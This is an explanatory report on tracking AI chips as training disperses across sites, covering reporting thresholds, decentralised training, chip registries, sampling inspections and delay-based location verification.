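# Tracking AI chips when training clusters can no longer be seen

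## What do cluster and cloud rules see, and how could that view fail?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them with fast links into a cluster that trains one model. They measure a training run by the total number of elementary calculations it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site held around 300,000, less than 2% of that stock.

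Governments are interested in computing power partly because it is hard to hide. Data and algorithms can be copied quickly, while a cluster needs a building, cooling and a very large electricity supply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. Most rules on AI computing therefore depend on cluster visibility, a regulator's ability to learn of large training runs from the data centres or cloud accounts that host them. How much regulators need chip tracking depends on how long that visibility lasts. Chip tracking proposals would follow the hardware instead, through registries of chip owners, checks on each chip's location, and features in the chip that report or limit its use.

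### Reports from operators, checks on customers

Regulators can require whoever runs a cluster or trains a model to report it, and they can require cloud companies to check on their customers.

The fullest attempt at the first was US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. Developers had to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data, and disclose their cybersecurity and risk management. Owners had to report any cluster within a single data centre whose theoretical peak exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, so the cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s. Running at 30% of its peak, a cluster just large enough to report could finish a reportable run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days.

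The order has lapsed, and the thresholds now in force apply only to models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises them. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law makes cluster owners declare their hardware, so regulators rely on developers to add up their own FLOP and report themselves.

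Cloud providers keep a second set of records, independent of what developers report about themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider already holds billing data and basic technical data on how its machines run. It could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a model or only running one, and how much computing the job has used, without reading the customer's code. It could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Banks have a similar role, since they must identify their customers and keep records so that the state can trace illicit money. Order 14110 took a step towards this system by requiring providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. It did not cover American customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues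 wanted to close.

### Training across many sites

Cluster and cloud rules both assume that a large training run takes place in a building or cloud account large enough to stand out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what hardware controls could achieve, calls that assumption "increasingly fragile".

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that cluster and cloud rules could miss. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across its own data centres, which are far apart. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet with no central coordinator.

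Frontier developers already train models across several data centres, and regulators can handle this. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre, and finds that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Each site would draw hundreds of megawatts, so a regulator could easily find it. But the regulator would have to add the sites together, which a threshold written for a single data centre does not do.

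Decentralised training is the harder case. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that it was impractical until recently because chips exchange updates several times a second during training. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in the ordinary way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years.

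Low-communication training gets round this by letting sites work alone for longer. Each of M sites holds a copy of the model, θ, and its own share of the data. It trains for a set number of steps without contacting the others and arrives at its own version, θₘ. The sites then pool the distance each has moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

An optimiser treats this average as one large update to the shared model, and every site starts again from the result. Synchronising every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold, and DiLoCo, the 2023 paper that introduced the method, found only a small loss of quality at that interval. Later versions also compress the updates. However, the total amount of computing rises because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI infers from published experiments that moving from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and that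 10,000 sites might need six times the FLOP of a single cluster.

In the most ambitious public demonstration so far, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet links, with contributors who could join and leave without anyone's approval. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Each update used work from at most 20 contributors, each expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising, so the slow links delayed training only slightly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on a conventional cluster with nearly twice the data. It scored slightly lower than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and *Covenant-72B*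 acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled.

The table shows a clear gap in FLOP between the three internet runs and the frontier. It uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token for the internet runs. The figure for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, follows from Epoch AI's comparison of it with the 10-gigawatt scenario.

| Run or threshold | Hardware | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
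| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Approved contributors, over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, 40 billion parameters | Approved contributors, over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion parameters | Open to anyone, over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| EU AI Act threshold | | 10²⁵ |
| California SB 53 threshold | | 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI's own cluster | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of the computing behind Grok 4, and frontier runs have been growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that internet training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but still judged it unlikely to catch the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small firms will struggle to gather enough chips. It based its benchmark for volunteer computing on Folding@home, a project that borrowed idle computers to simulate proteins. At its peak rate,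 the network could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

That figure is small for a frontier laboratory, but it is above the EU threshold. The distance to the legal threshold, which does not move with the frontier, is what matters to a regulator. Covenant-72B fell short of the EU's threshold by a factor of about 20 and California's by about 200. At twentyfold growth a year, a successor would cross the first in 2027 and the second around the end of that year. Recent growth looks slower. Training compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, and at that rate the crossings would come in 2028 and 2029. The slower rate is based on only two models, and either estimate could be far off.

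Large companies are meanwhile developing the same techniques for their own reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which groups of chips train independently and send pieces of the model to a central synchroniser, which carries on without any group that has failed or fallen behind. Its models matched conventionally trained ones at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. The paper's results for more than a million chips come from simulated failures, while its physical experiments used thousands of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a separate test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, a speed that existing connections between data centres can reach.

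Frontier training is still concentrated. Douillard himself calls tightly coupled systems highly effective for today's best models, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get the power. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest operators can adopt any improvement in decentralised training, so they will probably keep their lead. Training over the internet threatens the rules by producing models that exceed a fixed threshold, even though they trail well behind the best.

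### Smaller clusters and private hardware

Regulators could also lose sight of clusters without any advance in training over the internet, because a capable cluster no longer has to be large enough to report. Hardware thresholds measure speed and model thresholds measure total computation, so a cluster too slow to be reportable can still train a model above the model threshold if it runs long enough. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that Order 14110 made reportable, would reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 39 days. Better chips and more efficient algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer machines.

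Developers can make a training run even harder to see by dividing it into smaller workloads at several cloud providers, so that no single provider handles a job large enough to notice. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Providers might detect it by pooling what they know about their customers' traffic, but Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Modelling by Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that dispersed training can undercut per-cluster thresholds, though at a cost that rises steeply with scale. His recommended countermeasures include chip tracking.

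A simpler weakness of customer checks is that they only work when someone buys computing from a provider. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would extend a cloud provider's duties to such in-house computing, which would close the legal loophole, but the second set of records would no longer be independent of the developer. A university or small firm that runs a few servers of its own has no provider either. Customers can also take their business to a country with looser checks.

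Covenant-72B was trained openly: its developers published the model, and a public blockchain recorded the participants as at least 70 identifiers. Because these identifiers can change hands, a regulator reading the record would learn that a run was happening but not whose chips it was using. Kryś and colleagues worry that this could lead to a run with no single operator whom anyone could order to stop. Covenant-72B did not go that far, because it still depended on a validator to choose which contributions to accept and on a commercial storage service to pass them around. As of mid-2025, no training protocol was fully decentralised.

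Mueller, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the most pessimistic view. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. He has a point if the aim is to watch every processor, but a large training run still needs many fast chips wherever they are, and spreading them out increases the number needed. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues conclude that controls on the chips themselves remain valuable even as clusters become harder to find.

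A fallback based on the chips would have to establish who holds them, where they are, and what they are jointly doing. A report from one big data centre covers all three. When the hardware is dispersed, knowing one does not establish the others. A sales record can list a buyer who has since moved the chips, and a location check can confirm the country without identifying the user. Even with a complete list of owners and addresses, a regulator could not tell whether 200 small operators were training 200 models or one.

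## How would a chip registry work?

When hardware is dispersed, regulators first need to know who holds it. A chip registry records each covered chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction.

The main proposals have different aims. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted inspectors to check what randomly chosen chips had been computing, which requires a directory of owners. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a registry to help detect smuggling. It would be used by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests an international ledger of chip transfers, so that policymakers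 could learn how much computing power each actor has. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat a registry as groundwork for a treaty between states that do not trust each other.

### One chip, from factory to scrap

A chip's record begins with an identifier. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read on the hardware or through software. A government could too easily fake plain serial numbers, so Scher and Thiergart prefer a secret cryptographic key held in the chip or a "physical unclonable function", an identifier derived from tiny accidental variations in the silicon. Many AI chips already have some version of these features, but it is unclear how well they would resist a capable attacker.

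The factory makes many chips on one silicon wafer, then sends the wafer to other firms that cut it up and package the chips. Shavit would count output at the factory, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines, and record every later handover. If wafers or chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so each firm would have a reason to report handovers promptly.

At the first sale, the seller would report who bought the chip, and the registry would link the chip's identity to that owner. For exports, CNAS proposes attaching this duty to a licence that BIS approves by default, so that sellers could keep shipping as long as they filed the data. BIS already requires similar reports after shipment for certain high-performance computers. Some companies design chips for their own data centres and sell only cloud access. Because these chips are never sold, their records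 would have to start from the factory's report.

The operator then installs the chip in a server and declares the site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that the registry record the chip's serial number, ownership history, location, declared purpose and any transfer between organisations or across borders. Between inspections, the regulator must rely on the address the operator declared, unless the chip can prove its location remotely.

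Reporting duties in these proposals depend on a chip's owner and location, so renting the chip out would normally leave its record unchanged. A regulator who wanted the user's name would have to ask the cloud provider. CNAS does address the related problem of an owner without physical access to the chip, who must arrange any inspection with the firm that has access.

Repairs would require a lot of record-keeping. CNAS estimates that about 5% of AI chips in data centres fail each year, a rough figure that combines a manufacturer's specification with failure data from an older supercomputer. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would remove about 500 a year. Some would come back after repair, while others would be replaced by chips with different identities. The operator would need to log each chip it removed, and the repairer would need to log each chip it received. Otherwise, an inspector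 who found a different chip in a slot couldn't tell whether the original had been sent for repair or stolen.

Owners must also report resales. Scher and Thiergart would require the new owner's name and location at every sale, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* extends the duty to resellers. CNAS suggests that exporters' contracts also require customers to obtain the appropriate BIS licence before they resell. When a chip is lost or destroyed, the owner reports it and the record is closed. Shavit would investigate any owner who reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

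If an owner sells a chip without reporting it, the registry still shows the old owner and address, just as it would for a chip that had never moved. The regulator finds out only if it asks to see the chip or the chip turns up somewhere else. Under the CNAS plan, BIS could then investigate the owner and any previous owner, visit the premises, or issue a temporary denial order to stop the owner from buying more controlled chips. Such an order would matter a great deal to a cloud company but very little to a shell company set up to make one purchase.

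### Few factories, many later owners

Registering new chips should be fairly easy because so few companies make and sell them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide in 2023 that could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of high-end AI chip sales above 95%, so the US government could register nearly all of these chips at source by working with two or three companies. Secret production would also be difficult. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* judges that anyone trying to make untraced "ghost chips" would struggle to build a factory anywhere near the state of the art.

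After the first sale, more people have to report, and many are outside the registering government's reach. American rules on military technology already require US organisations to report certain transfers, but Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for enforcing such reports when both buyer and seller are foreign. The government could extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that failed to report. Convergence Analysis expects that US allies would object strongly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* offers the tracking of satellite ownership as a model, but acknowledges that AI chips are harder to follow because manufacturers make millions a year and the chips are easy to carry.

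Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of an ownership and location registry "High", their top grade, and think governments could design and introduce one in under a year. They have low confidence in this estimate, which assumes worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also expect the start to be hard, since millions of AI chips were already in use and they knew of no central record of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One year seems plausible for registering new chips as they leave the factory, but much less plausible for a full inventory of chips that have already changed hands.

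| Proposal | Purpose | Who reports | How the record is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Verify rules on large training runs | Every holder from the factory onwards | Random inspection of chips and their activity logs |
| CNAS | Detect large-scale smuggling | Exporters, then owners on resale, destruction or loss | Random inspection, by post or on site |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Show how much computing power each actor has | Producers, sellers and resellers | Audit of the transfer ledger |
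| Scher and Thiergart | Verify a treaty | Chip owners and data-centre operators | Physical counts, with cameras if needed |

For dispersed training, these designs differ most importantly in which owners they leave out. The CNAS registry covers only exported chips. CNAS cites a report that Nvidia would ship around 550,000 H100s in 2023, mostly to American firms, and the registry would not include those American sales. CNAS would also exempt small purchases, for example of eight chips or fewer, and Shavit would exempt individual buyers, in both cases as long as the exempt purchases remained a small part of the market. These exemptions made sense when the worry was a single large cluster, but a contributor to Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, could have bought the eight chips needed to take part and still been exempt.

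*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for a comparatively low registration threshold for data-centre chips, because keeping the records would cost little and governments could extend oversight much more easily later if smaller groups of chips turned out to be dangerous. A low threshold seems better if training might disperse, although it would cover many more owners who have never had to report anything.

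### Balancing the books

Once a registry has a starting figure, a regulator can treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium, by working out how many there should be and then counting them:

expected count = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction

Suppose a country with no chip factory starts the year with 200,000 registered chips. It imports 60,000, exports 15,000 and reports 10,000 destroyed, so it should end the year with 235,000, but inspectors count only 232,500. The missing 2,500 could have been smuggled, stolen, scrapped without a report or misrecorded. The regulator can narrow down the causes by checking other countries' records. If trading partners logged 17,000 arrivals from the country instead of 15,000, unreported exports account for 2,000 of the missing chips, and 500 are still unexplained.

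The same calculation works for a single company, with purchases and sales in place of imports and exports. Checking only the company's total can miss errors, because a surplus at one site can hide a shortage at another. Inspectors can find both errors by matching each chip's identity to its record.

Reports of destroyed chips are the least reliable entries in the registry. An owner who reports 500 working chips as scrapped lowers the expected count by 500 and can then sell them without the count coming up short. A regulator could compare the owner's reported losses with normal failure rates, but these vary too much to expose modest cheating. CNAS's figures for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, range from below 1% a year under the manufacturer's most favourable specification to about 5% in heavy use. A stricter rule would require the owner to hand over each dead chip with its identity still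 readable.

A registry would also have to account for chips sold before it opened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* envisages a census based on chipmakers' records and any registries that governments already keep. These would show the first buyer of most chips, but that buyer may no longer have them. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 alone. The wide range reflects how little is known about where existing chips have gone.

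If the census misses some chips, later counts will not reveal the omission. Suppose 20,000 chips sit at undeclared sites and never enter the opening stock. Both the expected count and the physical count leave them out, so the two counts match every year.

Physical counts can also be wrong at declared sites. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes how smugglers can pass an inspection with non-functional replica servers while the real ones run elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to check that each chip works and has the right identity. Scher and Thiergart also propose comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw, though they warn that this is difficult in buildings that mix old and new chips, or AI and ordinary chips.

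### Checking a sample

ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes checking a small random share of controlled chips, since companies sell millions a year and nobody could inspect them all. A small sample is enough because a regulator looking for large-scale smuggling only has to find one of the missing chips to open an investigation.

Suppose a share f of registered chips is missing. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen chips are all present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

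P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Rearranging gives the number of checks needed for a chosen level of confidence:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For 95% confidence, the required sample is about 3 divided by f, the share of chips that is missing. If the sample is a small part of the registry, its size depends on that share and not on the total number of chips. The same number of missing chips makes up a smaller share of a larger registry, so detecting the loss requires a larger sample.

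| Share missing | Missing chips in a registry of 10 million | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

CNAS applied this formula to a stock of 1 million exported chips. Detecting 10,000 missing chips with 90% confidence would take about 230 checks. BIS would repeat them every six months, for a total of roughly 460 a year. With 10 million exported chips, the annual total rises to about 5,000.

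Every two weeks, BIS would draw a sample of chips from the registry and tell their owners to send them to one of 30 US commercial offices abroad. The deadline would be too short to bring a chip back from Russia or China. Staff would scan each chip to read its identity, photograph it to check for tampering and return it within a day or two. Data centres already swap out failed chips, and CNAS calculates that inspections would add only 1% to 10% to the number of swaps.

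The whole programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and only $11.8 million for 5,000, because most of the money pays for permanent staff. BIS would need 33 people for it. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that the agency has fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million to police all American exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The programme would take more than a twentieth of the agency's staff and budget, and BIS could afford that only if Congress paid for it or the agency dropped other work.

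The formula assumes that a check always exposes a missing chip. If replicas or cloned identities went undetected in half of the checks, the effective share would fall by half and the 299 checks in the first row would become 598. Checks can also raise false alarms. If 0.1% of records are out of date for innocent reasons, 299 checks have about a 26% chance of finding at least one chip missing even if nobody has smuggled anything. A single failure is therefore a reason to inspect more of that owner's chips, but it does not prove diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

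The target of 10,000 chips also reflects the large clusters of 2023. A developer willing to train for a year would need far fewer, since about 1,100 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted were all individual H100s in one registry, 1,100 would be 0.007% of them. If those 1,100 were missing, a regulator would need about 43,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing. The largest version of the CNAS programme could carry out 30,000 checks a year.

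### Unregistered chips and joint training

Inspecting more chips does not help find unregistered ones, even if the regulator checks the whole registry, because inspectors choose chips from that list. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that perfect coverage would be very hard to achieve, particularly where a government can press its own companies to falsify their records. As a backup, Shavit proposes looking for undeclared data centres by other means, but this is less useful when the chips are spread over many small sites.

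A registry's effectiveness depends on how many chips are missing from it. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against distributed training, which needs extra chips. If the registry covers most of the world's stock, an evader will struggle to find enough hardware outside it. But Rahman also points out that newer training methods can combine different kinds of chip, so an evader could supplement registered hardware with older, unregistered machines. An owner with 700 registered H100s would appear unable to reach the EU threshold within a year at normal efficiency, but could do so with another 400 unregistered ones.

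A registry tells the regulator the most computation each owner could do with its registered chips. Even at full speed, an owner needs more than 300 H100s to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a year. The regulator can therefore rule out owners with fewer chips as the sole source of such a run and concentrate on the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would likewise limit data-centre inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks.

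That approach fails if the small owners work together. If 200 operators had ten H100s each, none could come close to the threshold alone, but their 2,000 chips together could reach it in a little over six months, or somewhat longer because dispersed training is less efficient.

Shavit anticipated that owners might collude, so he proposed treating them all as one large owner and sampling from the whole world's chips. This works only because his inspectors would also read a log of what each chip had been computing. Without the logs, they could examine all 2,000 chips and find nothing wrong, because every chip could be with its registered owner at its declared address. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that detecting a 10²⁵ FLOP run within 30 days of its end, with 90% confidence, would take about 232,000 checks a year, more than 40 times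 as many as CNAS would need to look for missing chips in a stock of the same size. At 1,000 checks per inspector, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

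## How can a chip prove where it is?

A regulator can't trust the address an owner has declared in a registry without location verification, which is any method of confirming where a chip is after sale. An inspector can check a chip in person, but only a remote method could check millions of chips regularly.

Satellite positioning can locate a phone to within a few metres, but it is poorly suited to data centres. GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of the buildings that house AI chips, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and the metal and radio interference inside make reception worse. An operator could mount an antenna on the roof, but the reading would then give the antenna's position rather than the chip's. Civilian GPS is also easy to falsify, and the regulator would have to trust a position calculated by the owner's equipment.

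*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, compares GPS with two alternatives. One infers a chip's position from nearby phone masts, wifi networks or internet addresses, to within about 50 to 500 metres in good conditions. The other measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and computers at known places, and is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne still prefer timing, because it relies much less on information that an owner could falsify and probably needs no new hardware.

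### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based verification uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place that times a chip's replies to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. To confirm which chip is replying, the server uses attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and the state of its software.

Attestation is already a commercial product. The chip holds a secret key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets others recognise the key's signature. In *cgpu-attest*, a toolkit for checking Nvidia chips, the developer doflink explains how the software part works. At startup, the chip computes a short code, or hash, for each piece of firmware it loads, and signs the list. The verifier compares these codes with reference values signed by the manufacturer, and any altered firmware shows up as a mismatch. Intel (2026) offers a remote service that performs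 such checks on Nvidia's H100 and B200. The result identifies the chip and its firmware but not the chip's location.

The landmark adds the location in four steps:

1. It sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot have prepared its reply in advance.
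3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. It converts the round-trip time, t, into a maximum distance, d, using the speed of light, c:

d ≤ c·t/2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and the chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 6 milliseconds (ms). Light can make a round trip of at most 1,800 km in that time, so the chip is at most 900 km from Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there. Any reply within about 13 ms would have ruled out mainland China.

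A fast reply shows that a chip is near, because a genuine reply can't arrive sooner than light could carry it. A slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far, because delays make a chip look further away than it is. The chip takes time to sign, and messages pass through routers, queue behind other traffic and follow indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a straight-line distance of about 7,500 km.

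Real delays can be long enough to make the formula useless. Brass and Aarne give an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Light could travel 53,000 km and back in 356 ms. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 133 ms could come from a chip anywhere in the world.

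This is why Brass and Aarne distinguish between locating a chip from scratch and showing that it is outside a restricted country, which is easier. One fast reply to one well-placed landmark can be enough to show that the chip is outside the country. To locate the chip, a regulator needs replies to several landmarks. Each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, so the chip must be within a circle around that landmark. The chip lies where the circles overlap, and that area is small only if the replies are fast and the landmarks surround the chip.

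### How wide the circle has to be

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so assuming that the signal travels through fibre shrinks the radius of every circle by a third. Brass and Aarne use the fibre speed in a case study based on real network delays. The table adds the stricter vacuum limit and the Malaysian example.

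| Chip and landmark | Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Mainland China ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia to Singapore (invented) | 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes, at either speed |
| Tokyo to Osaka | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | At fibre speed only |
| Shanghai to Osaka | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | No |

The chip in Tokyo is where its owner says it is, but a regulator using the vacuum limit could not clear it, because Shanghai is about 1,370 km from Osaka, just inside that limit. After a moderate amount of experimentation with real delays, Brass and Aarne think the vacuum limit might fail to clear chips whose owners report their location truthfully in more than half of cases. With a million such chips registered, that could leave over 500,000 to check some other way. The fibre limit would clear more of them, but it relies on an assumption about the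 route the signal took. A landmark in Tokyo would clear the Tokyo chip without that assumption, because the chip's replies would arrive much sooner.

A later design note with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and describes how a working system might get tighter estimates. The landmarks start by timing messages to one another. Because the distances between them are known, they can fit a curve that relates delay to distance in that part of the network and covers about 95% of the observations. A chip then contacts one landmark, which passes the chip's address to others near its declared location. Each measures the delay to the chip around 20 times and keeps the shortest reading, the one least delayed by other traffic. The landmarks combine their estimates into a probable region and repeat the process over hours or days. The system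 flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

Calibration produces smaller regions, but about one observation in 20 falls outside the curve, so a calibrated estimate is less certain than the light-speed limit. A regulator could use calibrated estimates to decide which sites to visit and rely on the light-speed limit when it needs proof.

Most of the evidence on precision comes from ordinary internet computers. The design note cites research that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and in the United States with similar precision using 450. The US result comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which reports locating machines within 100 km across a large fraction of the area it covered. Brass and Aarne cite a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were very well placed. The same physics should apply to AI chips, but their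 firewalls, host servers and signing times could add delays that these experiments did not include.

The number of landmarks also affects how long the checks take. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) warns that timing measurements can be very slow when there are many machines to locate and the landmarks are far away. The paper looks for ways to use fewer landmarks, which would help a system that had to check millions of chips.

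### Costs and working versions

Brass and Aarne estimate that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They think it would need several dozen landmarks at most. North America and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from restricted countries, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one for each major city or subregion. They very tentatively estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

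More recent estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The yearly range matches an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Both the number of servers and the price of each are well above the 2024 figures. Even so, $12.5 million a year is only about 80 cents for each H100-equivalent in the world stock Epoch AI counted. Following up on chips the system failed to clear would cost extra, and could easily cost more than the servers.

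Avellar and Grunewald say a rudimentary prototype already exists for the H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software on Google's machines. This suggests that a regulator or chipmaker could rent landmarks instead of building them. Neither source reports how precisely the prototype located a chip, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not whether they would work well enough across a whole country. The design note also recommends renting servers, but in data centres that connect directly to chip users' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

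Deployment could take as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years and describe the method's precision as relatively low. Their estimate may be longer partly because they were considering treaties between rival states, where each side would want more assurance than an exporter checking its customers would.

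Nvidia has developed its own version, a service for data-centre operators called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install software that collects data such as power use and signs of faults from their GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes). The service estimates each chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* compares the result to what other internet-based services can provide. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* likens its accuracy to that of IP geolocation, which looks up a machine's rough position from its internet address. Fudzilla reports that Nvidia plans to publish the code so outside security specialists can examine it.

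Fleet Intelligence could help an honest operator find a misplaced server. It is less useful to a regulator, because installation is voluntary and an owner who had diverted chips could choose not to install it. Accuracy comparable to IP geolocation is also a weaker assurance than an upper limit on the chip's distance from a known server. A regulator would want to see the raw round-trip times, check the signatures and know where Nvidia's servers were.

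Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip that replies by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of the stored key. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed. The manufacturer would record each chip's results before sale, and a landmark would later send the chip a request to repeat one of the races.

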